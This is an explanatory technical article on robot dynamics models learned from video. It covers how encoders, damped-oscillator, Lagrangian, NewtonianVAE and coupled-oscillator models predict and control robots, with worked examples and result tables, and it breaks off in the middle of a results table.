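# Interpretable robot dynamics learned from video: how the models work, how they control robots, and what people can read in them

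## Background: from camera images to a model that a controller can use

A dynamics model is a rule that predicts a system's state a moment later from its present state and a command. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles and speeds of the joints, and the command a set of motor torques. Engineers usually derive such rules from mechanics, but some robots can learn them from video. A camera films the robot while it carries out known commands, and a training program fits a rule that reproduces the filmed motion. Most models learned this way are neural networks whose internal numbers engineers can't interpret. A smaller line of work builds models from parts that people can read, such as masses, springs, strains, energies, maps of influence or short equations.

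A controller can use a dynamics model to predict what a command would do before sending it. For example, a swinging arm keeps moving for a while after the motor stops pushing, and a controller that doesn't account for this will miss its target. But a predictive model is not a controller until someone adds a method for choosing commands, as Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models*.

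### Why learn the model from video

An ordinary industrial arm has little need for a model learned from video. Its parts are stiff and precisely machined, its joints have almost no play, and a sensor in every joint measures the angle. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* that a chain of ideal rigid links describes such an arm well enough for an expert to write the equations by hand.

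A soft continuum robot is an arm of flexible material that bends along its whole length and has no joints to hold sensors. Its material deforms a great deal, responds with a lag, and weakens with repeated movement. The equations of continuum mechanics describe such materials, but solving them takes too long for real-time control, and the usual simplifications rely on assumptions specific to one design.

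Cost is another reason. The robots that Li and colleagues controlled include a $300 3D-printed pneumatic hand and a home-assembled arm with no sensors of its own. The arm's cheap motors have a lot of backlash, which is slack that lets a motor turn a little before the arm moves. A camera records the arm's actual motion, including the effects of this slack, which a model derived from the design drawings would leave out.

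The amount of video varies between studies. Li and colleagues used two to three hours from twelve cameras, showing the robot carrying out random commands. Krauss, Licher and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Visually Interpretable Oscillator Networks for Soft Continuum Robots from Video*, used fifteen minutes from a single camera, showing the robot driven by randomly varied air pressures.

### From image to latent state and back

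A video frame makes a poor state. Even after shrinking to 32 by 32 pixels in three colours it holds 3,072 numbers, and many of them concern lighting, texture and background, which have nothing to do with how the robot moves. Most methods therefore compress the frame first and predict afterwards. For the two-segment soft arm of Krauss and colleagues, one prediction goes like this:

1. The encoder, a neural network, turns the frame into ten numbers, the latent coordinates z.
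2. The rates of change of those ten numbers join them, which makes twenty. This is the latent state.
3. The dynamics model takes the latent state and the command (here, air pressures) and gives the latent state one frame later, a sixtieth of a second on.
4. The decoder, another neural network, turns the ten predicted coordinates back into an image.

To predict further ahead, the program feeds the predicted latent state back into step 3 with the next command and repeats, a process called a rollout. Krauss and colleagues tested rollouts of 30 steps, or half a second, in which the camera supplies only the starting state. The model predicts each later state from its own previous output, so a small early error persists and usually grows. The standard score is the image error, which is the mean squared error (MSE) between predicted and real pixel values.

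Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and dynamics model together to lower a single number, the loss. In this kind of model, the loss is the sum of three errors and a term that keeps the latent numbers in a sensible range. The first error is the difference between a frame and its reconstruction after encoding and decoding. The second is the difference between the real next frame and the picture decoded from the predicted latent state. The third is the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real next frame.

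The latent comparison is needed because a model can draw the right next picture and still go wrong at the following step. Watter, Springenberg and colleagues (2015) explained why in *Embed to Control*, an early system of this type. The dynamics model may predict latent numbers that decode to the right picture but that the encoder would never produce from a real frame. The dynamics model has not been trained on such inputs, so its next prediction goes wrong, and so does the rest of the rollout.

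They also tested this on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to swing up and balance. The full model succeeded in 90% of trials. The same model without the latent comparison never succeeded, although it predicted the next image about equally well (an average loss of 87.7 against 89.3, with a wide spread in both). Accurate prediction of the next image is therefore only weak evidence that a model is fit for control.

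Training also needs the image comparisons, or a substitute for them, because with only the latent comparison, an encoder that turned every frame into the same ten numbers would score perfectly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, list image reconstruction among several additions that prevent this collapse.

### Why one frame does not give velocity

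A photograph of a pendulum at its lowest point looks the same whether the pendulum is swinging left, swinging right or hanging still. The next position differs in each case, so no rule can predict it from the photograph alone. The prediction also requires the pendulum's velocity, which takes at least two frames to estimate.

The simplest recipe encodes two successive frames, subtracts and divides by the time between them:

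ż = (z now − z one frame ago) / Δt

*Continuous-Time Trajectory Generation from Discrete Observations with Stochasticity* (2026) uses this formula to turn three latent coordinates into a six-number state. Watter and colleagues instead stacked two images and gave both to the encoder, leaving the network to work out the velocity. Krauss and colleagues used the frames before and after to estimate how fast each pixel was changing, then multiplied by the encoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each latent number changes when each pixel changes. By the chain rule, the product is the rate of change of the latent numbers. The velocity is therefore in the same coordinates as the position, as a model built from springs and masses requires.

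Velocity is also harder to estimate accurately than position, because dividing by a short time step magnifies errors. At 60 frames a second, an error of 0.001 in each of two successive positions can become an error of 0.12 per second in the velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how well velocity could be recovered from latent models trained on images of CartPole, a simulated cart with a hinged pole. They trained a separate small network to predict the true velocities from the latent numbers and compared its error with that of a control with shuffled velocities. When the models received one frame at a time, the error was about 130% of the control's, so the latent numbers held no usable velocity information. With three frames, it fell to 10 or 11%. Position errors in one of these image-trained models were slightly above 1%.

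### The damped oscillator

Several of the readable models use one building block, a mass on a damped spring. Its equation of motion is

m·a + d·v + k·x = F

where x is the distance from the rest position, v the velocity, a the acceleration, m the mass, d the damping, k the stiffness of the spring and F the outside force. The spring pulls back in proportion to distance, and the damper resists in proportion to speed.

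Two combinations of these constants describe the motion. The natural frequency √(k/m) is how fast the mass would swing without damping. The damping ratio d/(2√(km)) determines whether it swings. If the ratio is below 1, the mass swings around its rest position with shrinking amplitude (underdamped). If it is above 1, the mass returns slowly without overshooting (overdamped). At exactly 1, the mass returns as fast as it can without overshooting (critically damped).

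With m = 1, d = 2 and k = 25, the natural frequency is √25 = 5 radians per second and the damping ratio is 2/(2 × 5) = 0.2. A mass pulled out to x = 1 and released crosses the rest position, reaches about −0.53 after about 0.64 seconds, comes back to about 0.28, and stays within 0.02 of the rest position after four seconds. Raising d to 10 would bring the damping ratio to 1 and remove the overshoot without changing the natural frequency.

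*Input-to-State Stable Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Stölzle and Della Santina, 2024) gives both formulas correctly, but the text just after them has a misprint. It sorts the damping regimes by whether the natural frequency, rather than the damping ratio, is below, at or above 1. That test would classify the example as overdamped, although the example overshoots by half. The natural frequency cannot determine the regime because its value depends on the unit of time, while the damping ratio has no unit.

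We can use the oscillator as a dynamics model by solving its equation for a and taking small time steps. We can check a two-step rollout by hand, starting from x = 1 and v = 0 with no outside force. At the start, a is −25. After 0.02 seconds, v is −0.5 and x is 0.99. After another 0.02 seconds, v is −0.975 and x is 0.9705.

Modeling a robot takes more than one oscillator, so the constants m, d and k become matrices, whose off-diagonal entries represent springs and dampers between oscillators. A small neural network turns commands into forces. Krauss and colleagues also learn the rest position during training instead of fixing it at zero.

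### Koopman models and neural ODEs

Two other kinds of dynamics model turn up throughout this field, often as the comparison that a readable model has to match.

A Koopman model advances the latent state by multiplying it by a fixed matrix and adding a term for the command. The idea goes back to Bernard Koopman, who showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system becomes linear if one tracks enough functions of its state. Suppose that at each step p becomes 0.9p and q becomes 0.5q + p², which is nonlinear because of the square. If we also track r = p², then r becomes 0.81r at each step, q becomes 0.5q + r, and a fixed 3-by-3 matrix updates all three quantities. The well-developed tools of linear control can then be applied to the model.

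Finding the right extra quantities is the hard part. Shi, Haseli and colleagues (2024) note in *Koopman Operators in Robot Learning* that an exact description may need infinitely many of them, and that adding more does not always help. For example, if x halves at each step, tracking x alone gives exact predictions, but tracking both x and sin(x) causes large errors for some functions. When the model is learned from video, the encoder has to find these quantities.

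A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) does not fix the form of the rule in advance. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach, in which a neural network computes the rate of change of the state and a numerical solver adds up the changes over time. The oscillator model works the same way, but uses a formula with three constants instead of a network. The network can fit far more kinds of motion, but its weights have no individual meaning, and Stölzle and Della Santina say that neural ODEs are usually hard to stabilise.

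### From a prediction to a command

In open-loop control, the controller plans all the commands in advance and the robot carries them out without further measurement. With a latent model, the controller encodes a picture of the target pose, then adjusts the whole sequence of commands until the rollout passes through the target's latent coordinates. Krauss, Licher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accurate Open-Loop Control of a Soft Continuum Robot* that latent models are rarely used this way, because errors accumulate over a long rollout and nothing corrects them.

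Closed-loop control uses new measurements to correct the robot's commands. The controller of Li and colleagues, for instance, computes a new command from the camera image about twelve times a second. The model can be less accurate because each new image lets the controller correct part of the previous error. Successful closed-loop control is therefore weaker evidence that the model is accurate.

Model predictive control is a form of closed-loop control that plans with rollouts. Watter and colleagues' version encodes the current image, searches for the ten commands whose predicted results come closest to the encoded goal with the least effort, and applies the first. It then encodes the next image and searches again, starting from the previous plan. The repeated searches take computing time, and Stölzle and Della Santina list slow control rates and short planning horizons among the drawbacks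 of model predictive control.

With a readable model, a controller can calculate a command directly instead of searching for one. To hold the example oscillator at x = 0.2, the command must supply a force of 5, because the spring pulls back with a force of 25 × 0.2 = 5. Feedback then only has to correct for errors in the formula.

### Three meanings of "inspectable"

The internal states of an ordinary latent model are hard to interpret. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) describes a simulated robot finger that pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A linear readout of the learned latent states recovered drag only weakly, yet the model's forecasts of how far an object would glide depended systematically on drag. An engineer who searched the latent states for a number that tracks drag could easily conclude that drag has no effect on the model's forecasts.

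Inspectable models are built so that a person can read some part of them, say what it represents and check it against the robot. The readable part differs a good deal from model to model.

Interpretability may mean seeing where in the image a latent number belongs. Krauss and colleagues call this visual interpretability and get it from an attention map, an image-sized map of how much each latent number contributes to drawing each pixel. Engineers mainly use it to catch mistakes. If a latent number follows a shadow or a loose air hose, the map will be bright there, and the model will probably fail when, for example, somebody moves the lamp. The map gives no information about mechanics, and Krauss and colleagues used it with Koopman models as well as oscillators.

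Interpretability may mean that each parameter has a physical meaning, such as a stiffness or a mass. Krauss and colleagues use the term mechanical interpretability when the learned masses, springs and forces correspond to the real system. An engineer hopes to compare a learned stiffness with a pull test on the bench, track its decline as the robot's silicone ages, or change one value after replacing a segment. These uses require the learned value to be a property of the robot, which a good fit to the video does not guarantee.

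A model can also be built so that it must behave a certain way, whatever values training finds. The example oscillator always comes back to rest because its mass, damping and stiffness are all positive. With k = −25, the spring would push the mass away and the rollout would grow without limit. Stölzle and Della Santina proved the corresponding result for a whole network of oscillators. If its matrices meet certain positivity conditions, the network has a single rest point and is input-to-state stable, which means that bounded commands keep the state bounded and the state settles when the forcing stops.

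An engineer wants this proof before switching the robot on, because no amount of test video can rule out the model's predictions growing without limit under an untried command. But the proof is about the model, and it applies to the robot only as far as the model matches it. Stölzle and Della Santina recommend their network for systems that lose energy and have one attractive rest pose, which fits many soft robots. A gripper that snaps between open and closed has two rest poses, so a model with only one would describe it incorrectly, even though the model is stable.

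## Pendulums and arms whose equations are partly known in advance

Early readable models described systems simpler than soft robots, such as balls on springs, pendulums and jointed arms, nearly all of them simulated. Researchers built part of the physics into the model and used training to find the rest. In 2019 they supplied the complete equation of motion except for its constants. In 2020 one group supplied only the general form of the energy, and another supplied little more than a rule for how commands act on the latent numbers.

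### Physics-as-inverse-graphics: a known equation with unknown constants

Suppose a video shows two balls joined by a spring. An engineer knows the equation for such a system but not the stiffness of this spring, and nobody has marked where the balls are in each frame. Jaques, Burke and Hospedales (2019), in *Physics-as-Inverse-Graphics*, built a model that learns to locate the balls while also estimating unknown constants such as the stiffness.

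The encoder divides a frame into one mask per object plus a background, and gives each object's position in pixels. A small network estimates velocities from the positions in the first few frames. The model then solves the known equation in small time steps to predict later positions, and the decoder draws the objects there. Training compares these drawings with the real frames and adjusts the equation's constants along with the networks.

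An ordinary decoder wouldn't work here, because it can learn to draw a ball anywhere for any pair of numbers. Raising only the vertical coordinate might also move the ball sideways. The latent numbers would then not be positions, and the equation would compute forces from the wrong distances. More generally, a sufficiently flexible decoder can compensate for wrong physical constants, so a good picture doesn't guarantee that the constants are right (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Physics from Video*).

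Jaques and colleagues use a decoder that learns one picture of each object, with a mask for its outline, and can only paste that picture at the coordinates it receives. It does this with a spatial transformer, a network layer that shifts, rotates or scales an image by given amounts. If the x coordinate rises by 3, the ball moves three pixels to the right. The encoder therefore has to output the ball's position for the decoder to draw it in the right place.

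A ball can still sit off-centre in its own learned picture, which shifts its coordinates by a constant amount and makes the distances between balls wrong. Training on predicted frames prevents this, because wrong distances give wrong forces and the predicted balls drift away from the real ones.

The recovered constants were all within 10% of the values in the simulator:

| Simulated system | Constant | True value | Learned value | Error |
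|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two balls on a spring | stiffness k | 4.0 | 4.26 | 6.5% |
| Two balls on a spring | spring constant l | 6.0 | 6.17 | 2.8% |
| Two handwritten digits on a spring | stiffness k | 2.0 | 2.18 | 9% |
| Two handwritten digits on a spring | spring constant l | 12.0 | 12.24 | 2% |
| Three balls attracting each other | gravity g | 60.0 | 65.7 | 9.5% |
| Three balls attracting each other | mass m | 1.0 | 0.95 | 5% |

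Jaques and colleagues learned either the gravity or the mass and held the other fixed, because video can't separate the two. Stronger gravity with lighter balls produces the same motion. Interpreting a learned constant also requires knowing the equation it belongs to. The text describes l as the equilibrium distance of the spring, but in the appendix's force formula both terms pull the balls together, which makes l a steady extra pull. An engineer would have to find out which is right before using the learned value of l, 6.17.

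In an experiment with the three attracting balls, prediction depended heavily on the decoder. The prediction loss was 1.39 with the pasting decoder and joint training, but 30.9 with an ordinary neural network as the decoder. Jaques and colleagues also tried training the encoder and decoder only to reproduce single frames, and the equation only to predict. That version reproduced frames best (a loss of 0.22, against 0.63 for the full model), but its prediction loss was 28.1.

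The control test used a simulated pendulum and 5,000 training sequences of 14 frames each, with random starting speeds and torques. The model estimated gravity as 9.95 (true value 10) and a scaling factor on the motor torque as 0.99 (true value 1). The controller estimated the pendulum's angle and speed from the last four frames, then used model predictive control to swing it upright. The model needed about as much data as PlaNet, a latent model without readable physics.

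The readable constants made the controller easier to adapt. When the experimenters changed the simulator's gravity, they could change g in the model to match, and the controller worked immediately over a wide range of gravities, whereas PlaNet would have needed more training. They could also give the controller a picture of the pendulum at any angle it could hold, and the controller would balance it there. The test favoured the model, though, because the simulator ran on the same equation as the model.

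A person can read the position and velocity of each object and the constants of the equation, all in pixel units. But the engineer must know the equation and the number of objects, and the background must stay still. Jaques and colleagues tested the model on the three-ball system with the wrong number of objects. With places for two objects, the model found two of the balls. With places for four, it found all three and left one place empty, but the equation still computed forces between the balls and the empty place. Predictions were poor in both cases.

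Later papers kept the given equation but changed other parts of the model. *Learning to Identify Physical Parameters from Video Using Differentiable Physics* (2020) also kept the pasting decoder, and extended the approach to objects that slide, collide and respond to pushes. *Neural Implicit Representations for Physical Parameter Inference from a Single Video* (2022) fitted a separate model to each scene, and needed only one short clip of each. *Learning Physics From Video* (Castañeda Garcia, Warchocki and colleagues, 2024) dropped the decoder, because one that can only move pictures around can't show a lamp fading. It instead compared predicted latent numbers with encoded ones, and added a loss term to stop the encoder from giving every frame the same number.

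The results on simulated video show that stiffness is much easier to recover than damping. The true equation was a damped oscillator with stiffness k/m = 4.0016 and damping d/m = 0.08. For three videos, in which an object swung, changed brightness or changed size, the stiffness estimates were within 3% of the true value. The damping estimates were 0.144, 0.089 and 0.910, and the last would make the predicted oscillation die out about eleven times too fast.

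The experimenter also still sets the number of objects beforehand, as in Khanbayov, Barhdadi and colleagues' *IRIS* (2026), a benchmark of 240 real videos.

### Lagrangian dynamics from images: only the form of the energy is known

Writing a separate equation for every machine takes expertise. Zhong and Leonard (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Lagrangian Dynamics from Images for Prediction and Control*, supplied a general form that covers many systems of rigid bodies, and let neural networks fill in the details. The form comes from the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy:

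L(q, q̇) = ½ q̇ᵀ M(q) q̇ − V(q)

Here q is the list of coordinates, such as the position of a cart and the angle of a pole hinged to it, and q̇ is the list of their rates of change. The mass matrix M(q) describes the system's inertia, which can depend on its pose. V(q) is the potential energy. For a single mass moving along a line, the first term is ½mv².

The motion follows from the Euler-Lagrange equation, a restatement of Newton's second law that works in any coordinates:

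d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) − ∂L/∂q = B(q)·u

The commands are u, and B(q) describes how they turn into forces on each coordinate. The derivative ∂L/∂q̇ is the momentum M·q̇, and its rate of change is M·q̈ + Ṁ·q̇, because M may change as the system moves. Working out ∂L/∂q as well gives the equation of motion:

M·q̈ + Ṁ·q̇ − ½ ∂(q̇ᵀMq̇)/∂q + ∂V/∂q = B·u

For a pendulum with a 1-kilogram weight on a light 1-metre rod, M is 1 and V is 9.8·(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle from hanging straight down. The two middle terms vanish because M is constant, leaving the usual pendulum equation, φ̈ = −9.8·sin φ + u.

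Zhong and Leonard used three neural networks to learn M, V and B, and combined them in the equation. Whatever values the networks learn, the model conserves energy when no command acts. This helps with long predictions, in which an unconstrained network can gradually add or remove energy. However, the model cannot represent friction, which this version of the equation omits.

Their printed equation of motion shortens the one above by combining the two middle terms into ½Ṁ·q̇, which is correct for one coordinate but not in general for several. *Reduced-order Control and Geometric Structure of Learned Lagrangian Latent Dynamics* (Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues, 2026) gives the full expression. For a cart with a pole, the short version halves the sideways force that the swinging pole exerts on the cart, and adds a force on the pole that should not exist. The two errors cancel in the energy balance,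 so checking that the model conserves energy would not reveal them. Training might compensate by distorting the learned masses, so it would be unwise to read M as a measurement of the cart and pole.

#### How the encoder finds angles

A pole at angle φ looks the same after a full turn, so one picture corresponds to many values of φ. Limiting φ to a single turn gives each picture one value, but that value jumps at the end of the turn. Zhong and Leonard's encoder avoids both problems by outputting the cosine and sine of φ.

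The other difficulty is that a pole's angle is easiest to estimate relative to its hinge, which moves with the cart. The encoder therefore finds the cart's position first, centres the image of the pole on the cart, and estimates the angle from the centred image. For the Acrobot, an arm of two links, it centres the second link's image on the end of the first, using a learned link length. This centring makes the encoder "coordinate-aware". The decoder turns the coordinates back into an image by pasting a learned picture of each body where the coordinates place it, as in physics-as-inverse-graphics.

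Zhong and Leonard replaced these parts one at a time with ordinary networks. Replacing the decoder made the coordinates hardest to read, and replacing the encoder had the second-largest effect. They also ran physics-as-inverse-graphics on the same systems. It worked on the pendulum but failed on the cart-pole and the Acrobot because its decoder cannot represent bodies attached to each other.

#### From potential energy to a controller

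The learned potential energy gives a controller directly, by a method called energy shaping. The command first cancels the slope of the learned energy, which for a pendulum means holding the weight up against gravity. It then adds a virtual spring that pulls towards the goal q* and a virtual damper that takes out speed:

u = B⁻¹·(∂V/∂q − K_p·(q − q*) − K_d·q̇)

The first term is the torque needed to hold the example pendulum at 30 degrees, which is 9.8 × sin 30° = 4.9 newton-metres. With K_p = 25 and K_d = 2, the controlled pendulum behaves exactly like the damped oscillator in the background section, except that its rest position is the goal. The engineer chooses the stiffness and damping, and no search is needed.

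The inverse B⁻¹ exists only if the commands can push every coordinate independently. A normal cart-pole has a motor on the cart and none at the hinge, so this controller cannot be used on it. Zhong and Leonard tested versions of the cart-pole and Acrobot that have a command for each coordinate. Given a picture of the goal, the controller raised the pendulum, the pole and the Acrobot's two-link arm upright in simulation. They show this in image sequences but give no success rates.

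For prediction, they trained on simulated sequences of 20 frames from 256 starting conditions, each under several constant commands. The table gives the average image error on test data, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian dynamics, coordinate-aware encoder and decoder | 1.83 | 2.81 | 3.14 |
| Lagrangian dynamics, ordinary encoder and decoder | 1.56 | 10.30 | 10.78 |
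| Ordinary network for dynamics, coordinate-aware encoder and decoder | 1.92 | 14.97 | 12.14 |

On the pendulum, the ordinary encoder and decoder did slightly better than the ones with built-in geometry. On the two systems with linked bodies, removing either the geometry or the Lagrangian raised the error at least threefold. Zhong and Leonard warn that image error is a poor measure of long-term prediction, and also compared predicted sequences of up to 48 frames by eye. The Acrobot is chaotic, so no model can predict it for long. When they mixed different commands within each training batch, the Acrobot model was not good enough for control.

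A person can read the coordinates, see each body's learned picture and plot the potential energy against the pose. The plots have the right shape, highest with the pendulum upright and lowest with it hanging, but the energy in joules can't be determined from the video, because doubling M, V and B together leaves the motion unchanged. This doubling would also leave the part of the command that cancels gravity unchanged, since it uses only the ratio of the slope of V to B. But the virtual spring and damper would push only half as hard for the same K_p and K_d, so the engineer has to tune those two to the learned scale.

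The engineer has to supply the number of bodies, a separate image of each one, the coordinates, how the bodies connect, and whether they slide or turn. All motion must be in the plane of the image. *Learning Interpretable Dynamics from Images of a Freely Rotating 3D Rigid Body* (2022) later removed this restriction for a single body that no motor drives. *Learning to Predict 3D Rotational Dynamics from Images of a Rigid Body* (2023) extended this to bodies whose mass distribution is unknown.

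Friedl and colleagues kept the Lagrangian and added damping. They controlled a soft plush puppet that a real humanoid robot held and moved, a much harder object than a pendulum. But their model learns from measured positions, velocities and forces instead of raw images. They point out that models trained on pixels had so far handled only systems with few coordinates. Stölzle and Della Santina also used the energy of a learned model for control, on a simulated soft robot.

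### NewtonianVAE: a latent space arranged for simple control

Jaques, Burke and Hospedales next wanted to use an even simpler controller, proportional control, which sends a command proportional to the remaining distance, u = K·(x_goal − x). Industry uses it and its extensions widely. It needs no model at run time, but it works only if pushing towards the goal in the latent space also moves the robot towards the goal.

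Latent spaces don't usually have this property. In *NewtonianVAE*, Jaques, Burke and Hospedales (2020) tested Embed to Control, the early system by Watter and colleagues, on a simulated point that moves in a plane. The model had four latent numbers, and the researchers had to plot them against the true positions to find which two represented position. Those two formed a tidy map of the plane, but proportional commands still failed to bring the point to its goal.

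Their own model separates position x from velocity v and updates them as follows:

v_new = v + Δt·(A·x + B·v + C·u)

x_new = x + Δt·v_new

A neural network computes the matrices A, B and C from the current state and command. (This B is unrelated to the B in the Lagrangian model.) All three matrices are diagonal, so each command affects only its own latent coordinate. The entries of C are always positive, so a positive command pushes its coordinate up. The entries of B are always negative, so the velocity term acts as friction.

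Proportional control works because of these signs. If one coordinate has A = 0, B = −2 and C = 1, a gain of 1 gives the command u = x_goal − x and the acceleration −2v + (x_goal − x). The coordinate then behaves as a critically damped oscillator that settles at the goal. If C were −1, the same command would drive the coordinate away from the goal. If C were not diagonal, a command meant to correct one coordinate could disturb another.

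The signs don't guarantee that the controller reaches its target exactly, because A can take any value. With A = −1, C = 1 and a gain of 8, a coordinate with a target of 1 stops at 8/9, where the command balances the built-in spring. Adding a term that accumulates past error removes this remaining error, and the researchers used such a term when they measured how quickly the controller converged. A large positive A could even overpower the command, so the design makes convergence likely but doesn't guarantee it.

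Jaques and colleagues trained the NewtonianVAE on 1,000 random sequences from each of three simulated systems: the point in a plane, a flat two-joint arm and a three-dimensional arm partly hidden from the camera. Proportional control reached the goal only in the NewtonianVAE's latent space. It diverged with Embed to Control, with an encoder trained on single frames, and with a version of the NewtonianVAE whose matrices were unrestricted. The unrestricted version's map of the plane also looked well ordered, so this last comparison shows that the restrictions on A, B and C are what made proportional control work.

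The arrangement also made it easier to learn a task from a demonstration. The two-joint arm had to touch three coloured balls in order, earning one point for each. The researchers fitted a small set of proportional controllers to the demonstration, each with its own goal, and used the decoder to turn the goals into pictures. After one demonstration, this method scored 3.0 out of 3, while a recurrent neural network copying the same demonstration scored 0.81. When random noise was added to the commands, the controllers scored 2.17 and the network 0.27. With ten demonstrations, the network caught up in the test without noise, but in the test with noise it still scored only 1.23 after a hundred, compared with 2.06 for the controllers.

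The real-robot test was much more limited. Jaques and colleagues recorded a PR2, a research robot with a seven-joint arm, as a pre-programmed planner moved the arm between six objects. They trained the model on 636 frames. On a separate 100-frame recording, the method correctly identified the six goals and which one the arm was heading for at each moment. The researchers never used the learned model to control the robot. Because they had so little data, they fixed A and B at 0 and C at 1, so the experiment tested how well the encoder represented position, and the model learned nothing about the arm's dynamics.

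A NewtonianVAE mainly shows a person which latent number belongs to which joint and what each goal looks like. A, B and C resemble a stiffness, a friction and a motor strength, but they vary with the state and depend on the encoder's arbitrary scale. The engineer does not need to supply an equation, image mask or list of bodies, but must know the number of independent motions, and each motion must have its own command. The joints also need limits that prevent ambiguous poses. For the two-joint arm, the researchers stopped the shoulder from making a full turn and let the elbow bend only one way.

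Later researchers applied the same latent equations to industrial tasks. *Tactile-Sensitive NewtonianVAE for High-Accuracy Industrial Connector Insertion* (2022) added touch sensing to plug in connectors, and *World-Model-Based Control for Industrial box-packing of Multiple Objects using NewtonianVAE* (2023) used them to pack boxes. *Learn Proportional Derivative Controllable Latent Space from Pixels* (2021) had the same aim but trained a different model, ProCL, and compared the two in three simulated environments. The NewtonianVAE again reached its targets, though it oscillated more near them than ProCL did. ProCL performed better in two of the three environments.

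## Coupled oscillator networks: controlling a simulated soft robot through learned springs

A soft arm has no joints or separate bodies from which an engineer could define the coordinates that Zhong and Leonard's model needs. In 2024, Stölzle and Della Santina introduced the coupled oscillator network (CON), which models every system as a set of masses joined by springs and dampers. Training finds latent coordinates in which these mechanics reproduce the video. Later oscillator models of soft robots build on CON.

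Researchers had already used networks of oscillators to predict sequences of data, but those networks had no well-defined energy, and their stability proofs covered only motion near a rest point. Stölzle and Della Santina designed CON to more closely resemble a typical soft robot, which has a well-defined energy and a single rest pose it always returns to.

### The equation of motion

The network has one oscillator for each latent number. Its equation is

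ẍ = g(u) − K·x − D·ẋ − tanh(W·x + b)

Here x lists the oscillators' positions, and K and D are the stiffness and damping matrices. The command u enters as a force g(u) = B(u)·u, where a small neural network computes the matrix B(u) from u.

The last term makes CON different from an ordinary set of springs. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and is almost a straight line near zero. With one oscillator, K = 2, W = 1 and b = 0, the total spring force is 2x + tanh(x). The stiffness is 3 near the rest position and falls towards 2 farther out, so the network can represent a spring that softens as it stretches. With several oscillators, W also combines their positions, so moving one can push another.

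### A change of coordinates gives the network an energy

This mixing can prevent the network from having a well-defined potential energy. Suppose moving oscillator 2 pushes oscillator 1, but moving oscillator 1 doesn't push oscillator 2. Someone could then gain energy on every round by moving the pair around a small loop back to the starting pose. No potential energy can describe such a force, because each pose would need more than one value. Making W symmetric doesn't solve the problem, because tanh flattens the force on each oscillator by a different amount.

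Stölzle and Della Santina solved it by describing the same motion in new coordinates, x_w = W·x. The equation becomes

M_w·ẍ_w + D_w·ẋ_w + K_w·x_w + tanh(x_w + b) = g(u)

with M_w = W⁻¹, K_w = K·W⁻¹ and D_w = D·W⁻¹. (Some versions of the paper print K·W and D·W, but substituting x = W⁻¹·x_w gives the inverses.) The tanh force on each coordinate now depends on that coordinate alone, so it has a potential energy, just as a single spring does. The potential energy of the whole network is

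U = ½·x_wᵀ·K_w·x_w + Σ log cosh(x_w,i + b_i)

The first part is the energy of ordinary linear springs. The second comes from the tanh forces, because the slope of log cosh is tanh. Together with the kinetic energy ½·ẋ_wᵀ·M_w·ẋ_w, these two parts make CON a Lagrangian system like Zhong and Leonard's model, except that CON has damping and uses a short formula for the energy instead of a neural network.

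The encoder outputs x_w directly, so training never uses the original coordinates. The three matrices must be positive definite, the matrix equivalent of being positive, so that any displacement stores energy in the springs and any motion loses energy to the dampers. The training program ensures this by computing each as RᵀR and adjusting R, a triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries, much as one could keep a single number positive by learning its square root. The conditions for the stability proof therefore hold whatever values training finds.

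### Why the network always settles

Without a command, the network can rest only where its spring forces cancel:

K_w·x_w + tanh(x_w + b) = 0

For one oscillator with K_w = 2 and b = 1, both terms on the left side increase with x_w, so their sum is zero only at about x_w = −0.30. The same holds for many oscillators because K_w is positive definite, which makes the potential energy bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point.

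A network with a single rest point could still keep moving forever. Stölzle and Della Santina ruled this out with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the rest point and, everywhere else, positive and decreasing over time. Total energy doesn't quite qualify because damping removes energy only during motion, so the energy briefly stops falling at the turning point of a swing, even though the system is far from the rest point.

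They fixed this by adding a small term that multiplies position by velocity. For the background section's oscillator, with m = 1, d = 2 and k = 25, one suitable function is

V = 12.5x² + 0.5v² + 0.5xv

Differentiating it and substituting the equation of motion gives its rate of change:

dV/dt = −12.5x² − xv − 1.5v²

The mixed terms are too small to outweigh the squares, so V is positive and falling everywhere except at equilibrium. When the mass starts at x = 1 with no velocity, its energy is momentarily constant, but V is already falling at 12.5 per second. In the full network, the tanh forces never make V fall more slowly.

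A command can raise V by pushing on the masses, but the rate at which it can do so grows only in proportion to the state's distance from rest. The network loses V at a rate that grows with the square of that distance. Far enough from rest, the losses are therefore larger, and the state moves back towards a region whose size depends on the strongest force applied, which makes the network input-to-state stable.

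### Predicting six simulated systems

Stölzle and Della Santina tested CON on simulated video of six systems, with frames of 32 by 32 pixels. A mass on a spring, a pendulum and a double pendulum had friction and received no commands. The other three systems were soft robots that moved in a plane. One had a single segment that could bend, shear and stretch, and the others had two or three segments that could only bend. For each soft robot, the researchers simulated 10,000 two-second motions, each under one constant, randomly chosen command.

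The paper compares CON with two kinds of neural ODE. In the plain version, a network computes the rate of change of the whole latent state. In the mechanical version, it computes only the accelerations, so the latent velocity is always the rate of change of the latent position. The paper also compares CON with recurrent networks, which update their state in discrete steps, including a simple recurrent network (RNN) and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose learned gates control how much of the old state carries over.

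The table gives the square root of the image error, averaged over three training runs, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. For the soft robots, the CON column refers to the medium-sized version.

| Simulated system | CON | Plain neural ODE | Mechanical neural ODE | GRU | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 0.0303 | 0.0264 | 0.0328 | 0.0267 | 0.2739 |
| Pendulum | 0.1303 | 0.1260 | 0.1650 | 0.1457 | 0.2378 |
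| Double pendulum | 0.1323 | 0.1324 | 0.1710 | 0.1329 | 0.1694 |
| Soft robot, one segment | 0.1063 | 0.2415 | 0.2494 | 0.1125 | 0.1011 |
| Soft robot, two segments | 0.1008 | 0.1867 | 0.1035 | 0.0951 | 0.1373 |
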